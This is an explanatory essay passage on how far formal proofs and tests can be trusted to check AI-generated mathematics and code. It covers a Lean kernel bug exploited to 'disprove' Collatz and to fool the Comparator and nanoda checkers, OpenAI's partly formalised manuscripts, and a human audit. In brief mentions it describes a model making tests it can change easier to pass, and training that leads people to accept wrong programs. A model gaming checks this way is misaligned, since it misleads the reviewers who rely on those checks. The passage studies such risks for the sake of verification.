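The difference matters when a statement is too long for people to check easily. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem listing the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptional cases on the list, and thought the proof by Axiom's system was the best evidence that the statement was right. The proof is good evidence that no definition leaves out a group, because the theorem would then be false, but it is weaker evidence that no definition is so broad that it covers groups that don't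 belong on the list.

Klowden and Tao add that someone could deliberately alter a definition in a shared library.

### When the checker is wrong

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI help. The conjecture says that you will eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the disproof exploited a bug in the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which anything follows. The developers released a fix an hour after the report.

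The bug also defeated Comparator, a tool that Lean's manual recommends for high-risk uses such as prize competitions and "unaligned AI". A person writes a "challenge" file containing only the statements to be proved, with the placeholder `sorry` where each proof should go. Comparator then checks the submitted proofs against those statements and a list of permitted axioms. This catches a submission in which the statement to be proved has been changed, but not an invalid proof that the kernel accepts.

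According to its page in Lean's package index, Comparator can also run a second, independently written kernel called nanoda. Nanoda did not have this bug, but the release note for Lean (2026) reports that Kumar showed how one proof could exploit both this bug and a different one in nanoda. A second kernel therefore protects well against accidental errors, which are unlikely to fool both kernels, but less well against a proof designed to fool both.

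### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model, about 45% of them with some code in Lean, a formal proof language. It withdrew three the next day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on a construction affected by the same error.

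None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, but this is very weak evidence that formal checking protected the rest, because all three withdrawals came from one mistake. More than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so a single mistake would probably have occurred in one of those anyway. A better reason to trust the formal proofs is that Lean's kernel checks every step, including the signs.

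A paper can include Lean code that does not prove its main result. Xena counted 290 theorems with Lean code and found that in about 38 cases the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more. A reader who assumed these papers' main results were formally proved because they came with Lean code would have been judging them by their appearance.

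Someone also has to run the checker, which can be hard. Xena's writer ran out of memory trying to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and succeeded only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* advises people to make sure that Lean is actually checking the proof, because a project can compile without errors if its main file never loads the file that contains the proof. In November, Xena's writer had no reason to expect OpenAI's release to fail such checks, but nobody had yet done them for many of the papers.

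Formalising a proof has quickly become easier. Klowden and Tao estimated in early 2026 that it took five to ten times as long as writing the original proof. By November, *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) was offering instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model could follow to verify their own results. As formalisation becomes easier, there will be more formal statements for people to read. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

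### An audit of ten earlier proofs

OpenAI had released a smaller collection on 1 August, with Lean proofs of all ten main results. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of the ten chapters and found no confirmed serious error in any main result, though some reviewers had checked much more than others.

They distinguish between the statement in Lean, the theorem in the manuscript and the achievement that OpenAI announced. Lean's kernel checks only the proof of the Lean statement. A person has to judge whether the manuscript's theorem means the same thing, and whether it is as new and important as OpenAI suggested.

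They propose that confidence should build up from five sources: generation, formal checking, human reconstruction, independent reuse and public correction. Generation supplies something to check but is hardly evidence in itself. The table shows examples of the other four.

| Source of confidence | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal checking | Lean proofs with no missing steps for the ten main results | Whether the formal statements match the manuscript |
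| Human reconstruction | A reviewer recalculated an important constant in Chapter 1 | The estimates that the reviewer did not rederive |
| Independent reuse | Another researcher proved a stronger version of Chapter 7's result | Whether both use the same definitions and assumptions |
| Public correction | Reviewers withdrew an objection to Chapter 6 | Mistakes that nobody has reported |

The objection to Chapter 6 shows that human review can introduce errors. A formula in the manuscript used a bar over a symbol to mean the probability of failing. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, which changed the meaning to the probability of succeeding. The reviewer's criticism was reasonable for the altered formula, but not for the one in the manuscript.

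Chapter 8 drew the most serious reservations. One reviewer wanted major revisions because the manuscript compressed several steps too much for anyone to check them independently, and Sienicki and Sienicki classify the chapter's verification as incomplete. These criticisms are fair to the written argument, but if the Lean statement matches the chapter's theorem, the formal proof establishes the theorem even if the written argument has gaps. The most useful next check would be to compare the Lean statement with the theorem.

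There are also fewer independent sources of confidence than there appear to be. Sienicki and Sienicki disclose that they organised the reviews and wrote some of them. They also caution that the 18 documents don't represent 18 independent reviewers, and that some of the follow-up research used AI.

### Who checks the check?

A reviewer can accept a test or formal statement because it looks right, just as they can accept a program or a proof. The assertion for `has_close_elements` would save a developer from inspecting the function, but it was faulty, and 82% of the programmers who read it accepted it. If the developer writes a second test to check the assertion, someone has to decide whether that test is right, and at some point a person has to accept something without a further check.

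Checking is still useful despite this regress, because it can leave much less to inspect. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, but the statement a reader has to check is only two lines long. AI can also make proofs longer without changing what they have to prove. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, had three models prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. The models' average proof lengths ranged from 375 to 702 words, compared with 314 in a standard English translation. Klowden and Tao recount that mathematicians responded in a similar way to earlier proofs that relied on long computer calculations, such as that of the four colour theorem, and began to isolate the computer's part in short, clearly stated results.

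The same tests can also check many outputs. Suppose a team receives 200 attempts at the same program and has 400 minutes for review. It could read each attempt for two minutes, which is about how long Kaufman and Murali's participants spent on each assertion. Or it could spend most of that time on one set of tests and run them on all 200 attempts. The second plan gives the team time to try mutants, look for missing cases and ask a colleague who knows the requirements. If the team also keeps the tests where the model can't change them, the model can't make them easier to pass.

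The disadvantage is that every acceptance now depends on the same check. A reviewer who reads 200 programs will make different mistakes on different ones, but a test that omits the age of 5 will miss that fault in all 200. The problem gets worse if developers train a model to pass the test. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training on the two easiest tests barely improved correctness, but people accepted more of the wrong programs. The team should therefore examine a fixed check more closely than any single output, and should still read some of the programs that pass.

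Tests and proofs reduce a reviewer's work much less when the requirement is nearly as long as the work being checked, or when nobody can state it precisely. According to Xena, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, currently needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's main library. A proof can show that a program never writes outside its reserved memory, but nobody has formally stated what it means for a model's advice to be harmless, so a reviewer still has to read the advice.
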